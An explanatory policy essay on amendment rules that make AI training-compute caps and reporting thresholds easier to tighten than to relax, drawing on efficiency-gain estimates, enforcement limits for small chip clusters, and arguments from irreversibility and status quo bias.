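# Amendment rules that make AI compute thresholds easier to tighten than to relax

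## What an asymmetric amendment rule is

Some AI laws and treaty proposals limit how much computation can be used to train a model. These limits have to change as the technology changes, so they need amendment rules. An asymmetric amendment rule makes a limit easier to tighten than to relax by requiring fewer votes, less evidence or less time to tighten it.

A treaty body of 30 states might be able to lower a training limit by simple majority but need two-thirds to raise it. If everyone votes, lowering takes 16 votes and raising takes 20. If 16 members vote to lower the limit and three of them regret it a year later, 17 members now want the old limit back, but they are three votes short. If opinion in that body swings around the halfway mark for a decade, the limit will come down several times and never go back up. This one-way movement is the purpose of the rule if a limit set too high does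 more damage than one set too low, but it is a defect if the reverse is true.

### What the thresholds count

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is a count, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because the counts are so large, people write them as powers of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 is a hundred times higher than one of 10^24.

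A planned run's training compute can be estimated as the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do this for 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. On their assumptions, each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so the set reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. By the same arithmetic, reaching 10^26 FLOP would take two centuries with those 16 chips, or a hundred days with about 12,000.

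A developer has to know these figures before training starts, if only to book the chips, and outsiders can find them out through sales records, power consumption and inspections. These are the main reasons to write the law in FLOP. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would rather limit what a model can do. They settle for compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. California's frontier AI law of September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), directs a state department to recommend updates to the definitions each year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

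Thresholds that use this proxy have to be amended because improvements in algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The factor by which this compute requirement falls each year is called the efficiency gain, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about three. Effective compute corrects for the decline by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains since a base date. With a gain of three a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years after the base date counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

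### Caps, reporting thresholds and the numbers now in use

A cap is a threshold above which training is forbidden. Training above a reporting threshold is allowed but must meet duties such as notification, testing or monitoring. Tightening either threshold means lowering the number so that it covers more training, and relaxing it means raising the number.

The duties can be light or heavy. A law Illinois passed in 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year. Fines run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law does not require developers to get permission to train. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, a run above the monitoring line needs written approval from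 on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so the line works almost like a licence even though it is called a reporting threshold. A drafter should settle early which kind of threshold the amendment rule will govern, because lowering a cap tenfold outlaws projects, while lowering a light reporting threshold by the same factor requires more developers to file reports.

Every threshold now in law in the table below is a reporting threshold. The caps are all in proposals.

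| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Reporting threshold | Law; figure unchanged in the text of 27 July 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Reporting threshold | Law; enacted September 2025 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Reporting threshold | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Reporting threshold | Enacted July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, main duties from 2028 |
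| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Cap on new training | Proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^23 | Cap on further training of existing models | Proposal |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^22 | Reporting threshold, with prior approval | Proposal |

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by decision, based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

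The three American states share a definition as well as a compute threshold of 10^26. Illinois joined when its governor signed the bill on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the heavier duties in these laws fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A legislature could therefore loosen the regime by raising the revenue figure, without changing the compute threshold.

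MIRI's later, shorter *Summary* repeats all three numbers from the November 2025 draft. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), has the same cap. It would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP and regulate training above 10^21 FLOP.

These thresholds cover very different numbers of models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 as of mid-2025, and MIRI cites an estimate of about 30 above 10^25 in the same year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26, but cites a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. So a reporting threshold can come to cover dozens of times more models without anyone amending it.

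The counting rules differ too. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw total and the 16-bit equivalent, and California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Whoever controls the counting rule can change the effective threshold without changing the number, and an amendment rule that protects only the number doesn't prevent this.

### The five parts of an amendment rule

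Anyone drafting an amendment rule for a threshold, symmetric or not, has to settle five things:

1. who may propose a change;
2. what vote the change needs;
3. what evidence its backers must produce;
4. how long the change takes;
5. what happens if nobody acts.

Any of them can be asymmetric. In the 30-state example, the asymmetry is in the vote, which uses a supermajority, meaning any required share above one half, such as two-thirds or three-quarters. Most people think of this version, probably because it is the easiest to see in the text of a rule.

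Control over who can propose changes is less visible and can be stronger. If any state can propose a lower cap but only the treaty's scientific secretariat can propose a higher one, relaxing the cap is harder than tightening it, even if both changes need the same 16 votes. If nobody can propose a higher cap, the rule is a one-way ratchet, under which the threshold can tighten but never relax. A rule under which no vote is large enough to adopt a higher cap has the same effect. Statutes can contain a similar device, an anti-backsliding clause, which forbids an agency to replace a standard with a weaker one. Both devices bind the body that holds the delegated power. The legislature that passed the statute, or the states that signed the treaty, can still rewrite it, so removing a ratchet is only as hard as amending the law that contains it.

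The asymmetry in Miotti's draft is in the evidence required. The agency that runs the treaty may adjust both thresholds, but it may lift the cap only if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence. Lowering the cap requires no comparable evidence. Miotti assumes that the thresholds will come down as algorithms improve. He does not specify what would count as compelling, although the strictness of such a rule depends mostly on that standard.

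Timing is the easiest part of the rule for drafters to adjust. A lower cap might take effect after 30 days and a higher one only after a year of notice and consultation, even if both require the same vote. The MIRI draft also speeds up some changes by letting the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk. After thirty days, the change needs the governing council's approval. This procedure can raise or lower a threshold, but few emergencies seem to call for more training, so it would mostly be used for tightening.

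The last part is the default, the rule that applies if the decision-makers do nothing. Usually the threshold stays the same. The EU's threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 in July.

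Scheduled tightening reverses that default. It lowers a threshold automatically on a timetable unless the members who want to keep the old number organise to stop it. For example, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by a factor of three each year would be about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, without any vote.

A sunset clause also works through the default, because a rule, an exception or a delegated power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Whether this tightens or relaxes the regime depends on what lapses. Letting an exemption expire tightens the cap, while letting the cap itself expire abolishes it. Sunset clauses are therefore not always cautious, though people often class them that way.

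This matters because one part of the rule can cancel another. Suppose the 30 states add a clause under which the cap lapses every three years unless a simple majority renews it. Raising the cap by amendment still takes 20 votes, but 15 members can end it at renewal by voting no, because a tie defeats the renewal. Someone who read only the voting article would miss this and conclude that the rule always favours tightening.

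### The Statement on Superintelligence

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public appeal released on 22 October 2025, has the same asymmetric form but contains no compute figure. It was published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported that the first signatories included hundreds of public figures from across the political spectrum, among them Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement has since collected 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Superintelligence here means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

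The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody should lift until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The signatories set these conditions for relaxing the prohibition but none for tightening it, for instance by extending it to systems somewhat short of superintelligence. However, a text that starts with a complete prohibition has less need of a procedure for making it stricter.

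Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, did not think "ban" was the right word for it. Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him describing it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The two descriptions are similar because a prohibition with stated conditions for lifting it is a safety requirement that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants it lifted.

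The Statement omits most of what an amendment rule needs, which is fine for a two-line appeal but would be a flaw in a treaty. It supplies a default (the prohibition stays) and a standard of evidence (scientific consensus), and "public buy-in" could become either a vote or a further piece of evidence. It does not specify who may propose lifting the prohibition, who certifies that a consensus exists, or how long certification should take. The institute's own poll of Americans, released alongside the Statement, found 64% opposed to developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That result shows support for having the condition, but not what share of the public would count as strong buy-in once the scientists had agreed. A drafter would have to settle all of this. If nobody has the authority to declare that the two conditions hold, the prohibition becomes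 a one-way ratchet that stays in place even after they are met.

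## How fast a fixed compute threshold goes stale, and in which direction

An amendment rule has to change the threshold often enough to keep up with the technology, so a drafter needs to know how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Let T be the threshold, g the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and t the number of years since the threshold took effect. After one year, developers can do with T what used to take T·g. After t years, a threshold still set at T permits effective compute of T·g^t, so the drafter has to lower it to T/g^t to keep the permitted capability the same.

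The table applies both formulas to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, at rates that researchers have proposed since 2024.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute a fixed cap permits after two years | Cap needed after two years to hold capability constant | Years until that falling cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 times the original | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
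| 10× | 100 times | 10^22 | 2.0 |
| 16× | 256 times | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 60× | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 |

The main difficulty is the spread between the rows. If a treaty body lowers its cap threefold each year when the true gain is 16-fold, after two years the cap will permit 28 times as much effective compute as intended. If the body instead assumes a 16-fold gain when the true one is threefold, the cap will be 28 times too strict, and under an asymmetric rule the members who notice may not have the votes to raise it.

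### Where the estimates come from

The familiar figure of a factor of three a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They took a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it learns from, and replaced real size and data with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially. They estimated the growth rates from 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their central estimate as a halving of the compute needed for a fixed performance every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* probably takes its range of 2 to 6 from the same estimate.

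This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Its data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. They leave out post-training, the later stages that turn the model into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a recalculation with updated data that widens the uncertainty interval to between 1.5 and 64.

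Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about six. Their first problem was that tests wear out: within a year or two the best models score near the maximum, and the test no longer separates them. So they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. They then fitted a line,

C = k · log F + b,

where C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k gives the capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same recipe, and b gives the quality of the recipe. To isolate k they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the recipe stays the same within a family, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

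k is estimated from only twelve models, and because it is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it become large errors in the result. The first two Llama families give annual gains of five and four, while the third, Llama 3.1, gives twenty. The paper treats the third figure as suspect but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to drop it, and its full range runs from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models gives nine, with a range from 3 to 40.

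The same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the gain much higher, at 16× to 60× per year. Its author, Aaron Scher, did not use the modelling. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, he marked every model that had reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through the marks. The slopes ranged from 2× per year at one score to almost 30,000× at another. Their median was 16×, and an average using Scher's own weights was 57×, which he rounds up to 60×.

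The slope of almost 30,000 is due in large part to the timing of two model releases. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach a score of 45, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with, by outside estimates, far less compute. The difference does not reflect a tenfold efficiency gain made in that week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another suspect model, the weighted average fell from 60 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. Excluding the score of 45 from the average lowers it to about 25. The median therefore looks much more reliable than the weighted average.

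One critic, commenting on Scher's post, argued that the method is unreliable because its results vary so widely. Yet the two made similar forecasts. Scher expected the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, to fall about 20-fold within a year, and the critic expected about 13-fold. The critic cautioned, however, that the index would tend to overrate newer models, partly because developers tune them to the tests.

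Some of the gap between 6 and 16 comes from measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up, or how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers know that the goal is reachable, and they can train on the output of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify, because they wanted to know what a developer gets from the compute in its own training run.

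Catch-up is usually the better rate for a cap, since the main worry is that somebody will reproduce a known dangerous capability with less compute than the cap allows. But catch-up can't continue indefinitely because, as Epoch AI points out, distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability without opening up higher ones. Suppose a worldwide cap of 10^24 stopped all larger runs when the best models had used about 10^26. At a catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, runs under the cap would make up that factor of 100 in 1.1 years. After that, they would have no better model to copy, and further gains would have to come from new methods and data. The 3,600-fold figure in the table is therefore an extreme case for a worldwide cap. Catch-up would slow less under a cap in one country, because developers there could keep copying larger models from abroad.

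Epoch AI's overview puts the rate at about 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author, who worked on several of the earlier estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". One of his papers assumed that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given time, and he accepts that dropping this assumption might make the measured growth rate up to nine times slower. Other estimates are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 3.2x annual decline in the price of running open models at a fixed performance, after allowing for cheaper hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4x a year in 2025.

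All these figures apply one rate of efficiency improvement at every scale, which may be wrong in a way that matters for low thresholds. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained old and new model designs in small experiments and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves more compute the larger the run. By Epoch AI's account, it was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating this trend to 10^23 gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, or 2.2 times a year. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, a threshold of 10^22 goes stale more slowly than one of 10^25, and a cap that stops runs from growing also prevents some of the efficiency gains.

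Policy can also change the rate. The MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms and lets monitored runs use only approved techniques. If that worked, the cap would hardly drift. Without such restrictions, a factor of 10 a year is a reasonable planning figure, and a factor of 3 looks more like a lower bound than a central estimate. Progress can also come in jumps that don't show up in an average. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the historical rate. If a treaty body needed a year to change its cap, the cap would be outdated for that whole year after such a discovery.

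### How low a cap can go

MIRI set its cap a little below the training compute of the best open models of 2025, partly to leave a buffer. DeepSeek-R1, one of those models, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is four times the cap. Runs under the cap would use up that buffer in 15 months if training efficiency triples each year, and in six months if it improves sixteenfold each year. In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI imagines the agreement taking one to two years to come into force, by which time the buffer could be gone.

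Repeatedly lowering the threshold works only while inspectors can detect a run that breaks it. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, so a cap at or below 10^22 would forbid runs that a small company could complete in about a week on unmonitored hardware. A cap that starts at 10^24 and tracks capability reaches 10^22 in 4.2 years at the slowest rate and 1.1 years at the fastest (last column of the table).

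Enforcement weakens well before the cap falls to 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen chips need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough that somebody might notice, but they need only about ten weeks to reach 10^23. A cap that starts at 10^24 falls to 10^23 in about two years at an annual gain of 3x, or ten months at 16x, and takes twice as long to fall to 10^22.

One response is to monitor smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8, which would double the time a hidden run takes. But efficiency gains would cancel that doubling in under eight months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and in three months if it improves sixteenfold. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. According to the draft, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too. Detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and expected to be seriously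 difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that even the 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

The draft's reporting threshold would become impractically low sooner than its cap. It starts at 10^22, so if the two fall by the same factor, it will have reached 10^20 by the time the cap reaches 10^22. A single H100 performs 10^20 operations in about 27 hours. A commenter on MIRI's post thought 10^20 FLOP might one day be enough to build superintelligence, and argued that any plan should avoid having to enforce a limit that low because doing so would be very impractical.

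In *The Closing Window*, a later MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) describes another way around a low cap. Developers may learn to train one model across many small clusters, each legal on its own. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might avoid detection by the providers. Barnett expects that controlling AI through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, unlike, say, a government's refusal to accept inspections.

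On these figures, a cap that tracks capability lasts between one and four years unless research limits slow the drift. An amendment rule that makes tightening easy helps during that period but can't extend it, because by the end inspectors can no longer find the chips, even if there are enough votes to lower the cap.

### Why a reporting threshold catches more models each year

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold more permissive, but growing budgets push more models over it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models a threshold will cover as compute grows. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divided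 that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts of the total number of covered models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
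| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The yearly additions grow as well. On the median forecast, 32 new models pass 10^25 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

When Kumar and Manning published in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The evidence for 2026 is vaguer. Crowell & Moring reported a handful of models above 10^26, which would fit the forecast for the end of 2025, but the count would have to grow quickly to reach the forecast of 24 by December 2026. The forecast may be too high, or the count may be too low because developers publish too little for outsiders to estimate the compute behind some leading models.

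The forecast has known biases in both directions. Its medians lean low because its data cover only notable models. Kumar and Manning also leave out companies that modify somebody else's model, though a regulator might have to count them. In the other direction, the forecast includes models that developers offer only in other jurisdictions, which a regulator would not count.

Many of the models that the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold catches will be far from the frontier. The median forecast for the end of 2028 has three models above 10^28 FLOP, and a model just over the EU threshold would have used less than a thousandth of their compute. Whether the law should cover such a model depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from being ahead of all other models, with abilities nobody has yet studied or defended against, the threshold has become too broad. But it may have become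 too narrow if the danger comes from an absolute level of ability. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could have matched it by the middle of 2025 with just under 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the law presumes systemic risk.

The same fixed number can be too loose as a cap and too broad as a reporting threshold. The cap then needs to be lowered and the reporting threshold raised, which is a good reason to give them separate amendment rules. A rule that makes every increase difficult suits the cap, but it leaves the reporting threshold covering more and more models, and developers can use that to argue for raising both.

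Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with an interval of roughly 6 to 35. That stability would suit a regulator with a fixed staff, but a relative threshold relaxes without a vote, because when the largest run grows fivefold, the threshold in FLOP does too. A supermajority requirement for raising the ratio would not prevent this.

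### What training compute leaves out

Even a perfectly updated compute threshold measures only one input to a model's abilities. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one, but the usual count covers only the smaller model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of the compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP may therefore have much of the capability of another developer's model trained with 10^26. A counting rule could add the larger model's compute to the total, but a regulator would have to know which models a developer had distilled from, and for many models there is no public information even on whether distillation took place.

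Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, creates a different problem because it can improve a model far more than its share of the compute would suggest. A well-drafted counting rule includes that compute but doesn't capture the outsized effect. Developers use reinforcement learning in post-training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on tests of science and mathematics. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he studied, though xAI's Grok 4 used far more. Nobody has a reliable trend for these gains, because developers publish so little about the compute they use to achieve them.

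Compute used for inference (running a finished model) doesn't count as training. Reasoning models do better when they work for longer, so developers can gain some capability after training ends. This also inflates Scher's estimate, because he scored each reasoning model at its highest effort and compared it with older models that answered immediately. He doubts this matters much for catastrophic risk, since running costs are small compared with what many malicious actors could spend. He cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

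A developer held below a cap on training compute might get around it by training less and running the model for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate for the opposite trade, in which developers cut inference compute roughly tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute in training. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well, which Barnett considers much harder than monitoring training. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

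MIRI bases its whole treaty on FLOP but accepts much of this criticism. Citing a 2024 critique by Hooker, among other sources, it acknowledges that better data and algorithms often let a smaller training run outperform a larger one. It also acknowledges that the effects of post-training and inference are uncertain, and that nobody has fully settled how to count the operations.

According to Kumar and Manning, Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on Heim and Koessler's work to compare three positions for the filter. A threshold above the frontier, at 10^26, would catch models whose new capabilities are hard to predict. At the frontier, 10^25, models might already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24, would be the most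 cautious choice but might burden developers unnecessarily. A fixed threshold's position changes as the frontier advances. By that paper's account, 10^26 was above the frontier in early 2025, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 models will exceed it by the end of 2026.

The filter argument supports reporting thresholds much better than caps. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork and an evaluator finds little to worry about. A cap alone involves no later examination, so it forbids a harmless large run and permits a dangerous small one. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine, and pause monitored runs below the cap if the model shows worrying abilities.

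## Whether relaxing should be harder than tightening

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, so any body that caps it will sometimes set the cap too low and forbid harmless models, and sometimes set it too high and allow dangerous ones. The simplest argument for making caps hard to raise is that allowing a dangerous model does far more harm than forbidding a harmless one.

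Suppose that raising a cap would bring a benefit B if the larger models turn out to be safe, and a loss L if they don't. Let p be the probability of harm. The expected gain from raising the cap is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss is 99 times the benefit, the body should raise the cap only when it puts the probability of harm below 1%. That limit on the probability is 10% if the loss is 9 times the benefit and 0.1% if it is 999 times.

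Nobody can measure the ratio of L to B, and it varies with the purpose of the cap. MIRI distinguishes a cap meant to prevent superintelligence from one meant to stop AI from advancing past today's best models, which might appeal to someone worried about job losses. A ratio of 99 may be far too low for preventing superintelligence, but it is hard to defend for the other cap. Even a strict cap does not bring p to zero. MIRI describes its own cap of 10^24 FLOP as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with that much compute and the methods available when the agreement begins.

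Unequal losses justify a strict standard of safety, but they give no reason to make relaxing a cap harder than tightening it. If the same ratio applies to the models a cap already permits, the body should lower the cap whenever those models have more than a 1% chance of doing harm. A body that followed this reasoning would end up with a low cap, but it could use a simple majority to move the cap either way.

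### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

One argument for making a cap harder to relax than to tighten is that a body that sets it too low can raise it later, but nobody can untrain a dangerous model once copies have spread. Environmental economists worked out the general form of this argument in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) addressed a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as if it were certain. The OECD credits them and Henry (1974) with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

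For example, suppose L is still 99B and the probability of harm is 0.5%, low enough for the inequality to favour raising the cap. Suppose also that a year of testing would reveal whether the larger models are safe, and that waiting a year would lose a tenth of the benefit.

| Choice | Result if safe (99.5%) | Result if unsafe (0.5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap now | B | −99B | 0.5B |
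| Test for a year, then decide | 0.9B | 0 | 0.9B |
| Never raise it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as acting now. If c is the share of the benefit lost by waiting, raising the cap immediately is better only if p is below cB/(cB + L). In this case, that limit is about 0.1%, a tenth of the original limit.

As the OECD points out, uncertainty and irreversibility favour delay only if there is also an opportunity to gather new information. If the tests were useless, the body would lose a tenth of the benefit by waiting and learn nothing. In this example, the tests would have to catch about a fifth of the unsafe models to make up for the year's delay, assuming they never failed a safe one. MIRI gives one reason to expect a halt to produce new information. Scaling laws are based on fixed algorithms and data, so they can't forecast the whole field while both are improving, but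 they might give solid predictions if the halt stopped that progress. However, MIRI also warns that current evaluations often fail to draw out what a model can do.

The case for waiting is clearest when the choice is all or nothing. A compute cap can be raised gradually, and economists have disputed how far the argument extends to gradual choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up benefits now for benefits later. The body that sets the cap can also learn by raising it slightly and studying the models that result, provided the first increase isn't itself dangerous.

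The standard reply is that delay also does irreversible harm. If a larger model would have led to a treatment three years sooner, raising the cap later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. Even MIRI accepts that a cap set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". An essay on the general problem, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It argues that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes misses a window of opportunity altogether.

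In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) makes a related criticism of versions of the precautionary principle that call for special caution where harm is irreversible. He objects that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. If so, a principle against risking irreversible losses forbids both raising the cap, which might allow the release of a dangerous model, and keeping it, which might block a better model that would have saved lives. Calling only one of these losses irreversible doesn't settle the choice, so a drafter has to compare their sizes.

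In the worked example, waiting beats acting now as long as it loses less than about half the benefit. At a loss of a tenth a year, that allows a wait of just under five years. MIRI compares its approach to braking in fog when there is a cliff somewhere ahead. The comparison is fair for a short stop, but it leaves out how a decade-long stop would affect the passengers' plans.

Irreversibility is an awkward justification for requiring a supermajority to relax a cap. Tightening is the cautious choice because the body can reverse it, and a supermajority requirement makes it harder to reverse. A one-way ratchet rules out raising the cap at all, whatever the body later learns. Irreversibility is a good reason to require tests, and time to carry them out, before a cap goes up, but a much weaker reason to require extra votes once the results are in.

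### Why inertia protects the number in force

People also tend to stick with whatever is already in place, which the argument so far has left out by assuming that members judge each proposal on its merits. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested this tendency with a questionnaire given to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of an MBA. In the neutral version of one question, the student had inherited a large sum of money and had to choose an investment. In the other versions, much of the inheritance was already in one of the investments, and the student could switch at insignificant cost. No student saw two versions of the same question.

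Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers to six such questions. If a share N of the students chose an option in the neutral version, their fitted line predicts a share of 0.17 + 0.83N when that option was the status quo and 0.83N when another option was. An option that would split a two-way vote evenly therefore wins by about 59% to 41% if it is the status quo. The advantage is relatively larger with more alternatives. Among four options, one that only 9% would choose in the neutral version can still come first if it is the status quo, so an existing cap is most likely to survive when a body votes on several possible new caps at once.

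Another question more closely resembles choosing a compute threshold. Students played a water commissioner who had to divide supplies between a town and its farmers during a drought, with figures for what each needed. Each student learned that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, and the mean allocations they chose were 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. The students mostly followed other considerations, but their mean allocations still differed by about a quarter as much as the inherited figures did.

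A third test had students choose an airline's fleet for each of two years, and they could change it at no cost. Given a bad economic forecast, 43% chose the larger fleet if it was their first forecast, compared with 57% if they had already chosen a fleet under a good one, mostly because they kept that earlier choice. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the difference could easily be chance, but their situation resembles that of a body whose cap no longer suits the technology.

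The basic effect has replicated fairly well. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four of the original scenarios in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online, and found strong support for the effect in three, including a budget allocation. It did not repeat the water question.

These choices were all hypothetical, and the people making them had nothing at stake. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected the bias to be stronger in real decisions, since officials may have defended the existing policy in public and may work in organisations that press them to keep it. That seems plausible for a treaty body, though a technical staff whose job is to propose new numbers might weaken the bias.

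The bias in these results protects whatever number is in force, whether low or high. For a cap, this favours relaxation, because efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap threefold or more each year. Members who want a looser cap can therefore get one by keeping the number where it is, without winning a vote to raise it.

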